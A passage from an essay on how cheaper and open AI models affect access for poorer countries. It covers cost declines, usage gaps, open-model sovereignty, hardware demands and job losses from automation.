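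Influenza viruses are dangerous too, so the contrast with biology is only partial. Countries share them through laboratories that have to meet safety standards, which is similar to letting approved users work with a model on a company's computers. But a model, unlike a virus sample, can be sent over the internet to thousands of people very quickly. In 2023 Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights within about a week.

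This difference worsens the old failure to transfer technology by adding a serious reason to withhold it and a convenient excuse for companies that want to protect their market. But a government that worries about misuse could still share money, for example by paying for clinics or electricity, without increasing the risk from AI, so security concerns don't justify sharing nothing.

### Falling prices and open models

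Competition may spread AI more widely than any agreement could. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

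At Epoch's average rate of decline, the $18 cost in GovAI's example would fall to about 11 cents in two years, from 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia to 0.1%. That is the cost of a model of the same ability, and people who want the newest one will still pay more. But for many everyday uses, such as translation or help with schoolwork, the price of the model should soon matter much less than the price of a phone and a connection.

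AI use is already substantial in some poorer countries. Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Such surveys probably reach office workers more easily than farm labourers, so the figure may overstate use across the whole workforce. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had widened slightly in six months. Cheaper AI had not closed it, which is unsurprising when so many people lack reliable internet access.

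Open models reduce the risk of losing access, because nobody else can switch off a copy that a country runs itself. They are also popular where people have little money. Microsoft's institute estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot based on open models, two to four times as much as people in other regions. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) argues that most countries cannot realistically become fully independent in AI, but that they do not have to depend on the United States or China.

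Running the best open models still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly the capacity of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most users would rent access from a cloud provider, which could cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could restrict its companies' future models, though it could not recall those that people have already downloaded.

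Competition has also made medicines cheaper. Vincristine, one of the periwinkle drugs, is now a cheap generic, so patients in poor countries may have gained more from the end of its patent than from any benefit-sharing law. But the drug is useful only where a hospital can diagnose cancer and treat it safely. AI has the same limitation, although an app can reach people much faster than a hospital.

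Falling prices also do not replace lost income. GovAI notes that AI automation could erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries. A call-centre worker in Manila might get an excellent AI tutor for almost nothing but lose her job to a similar system. If competition keeps prices low, developers may never earn enough to owe much under a windfall clause, so there could be little money to compensate her.

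Cheap and open models solve much of the access problem for people who already have electricity, a device and a connection. They do little about the lack of skills and infrastructure, and could worsen the loss of income among people whose work AI replaces. This is a good reason to spend less on subsidised subscriptions and more on what people need to use AI well, or on helping those who lose work to it.
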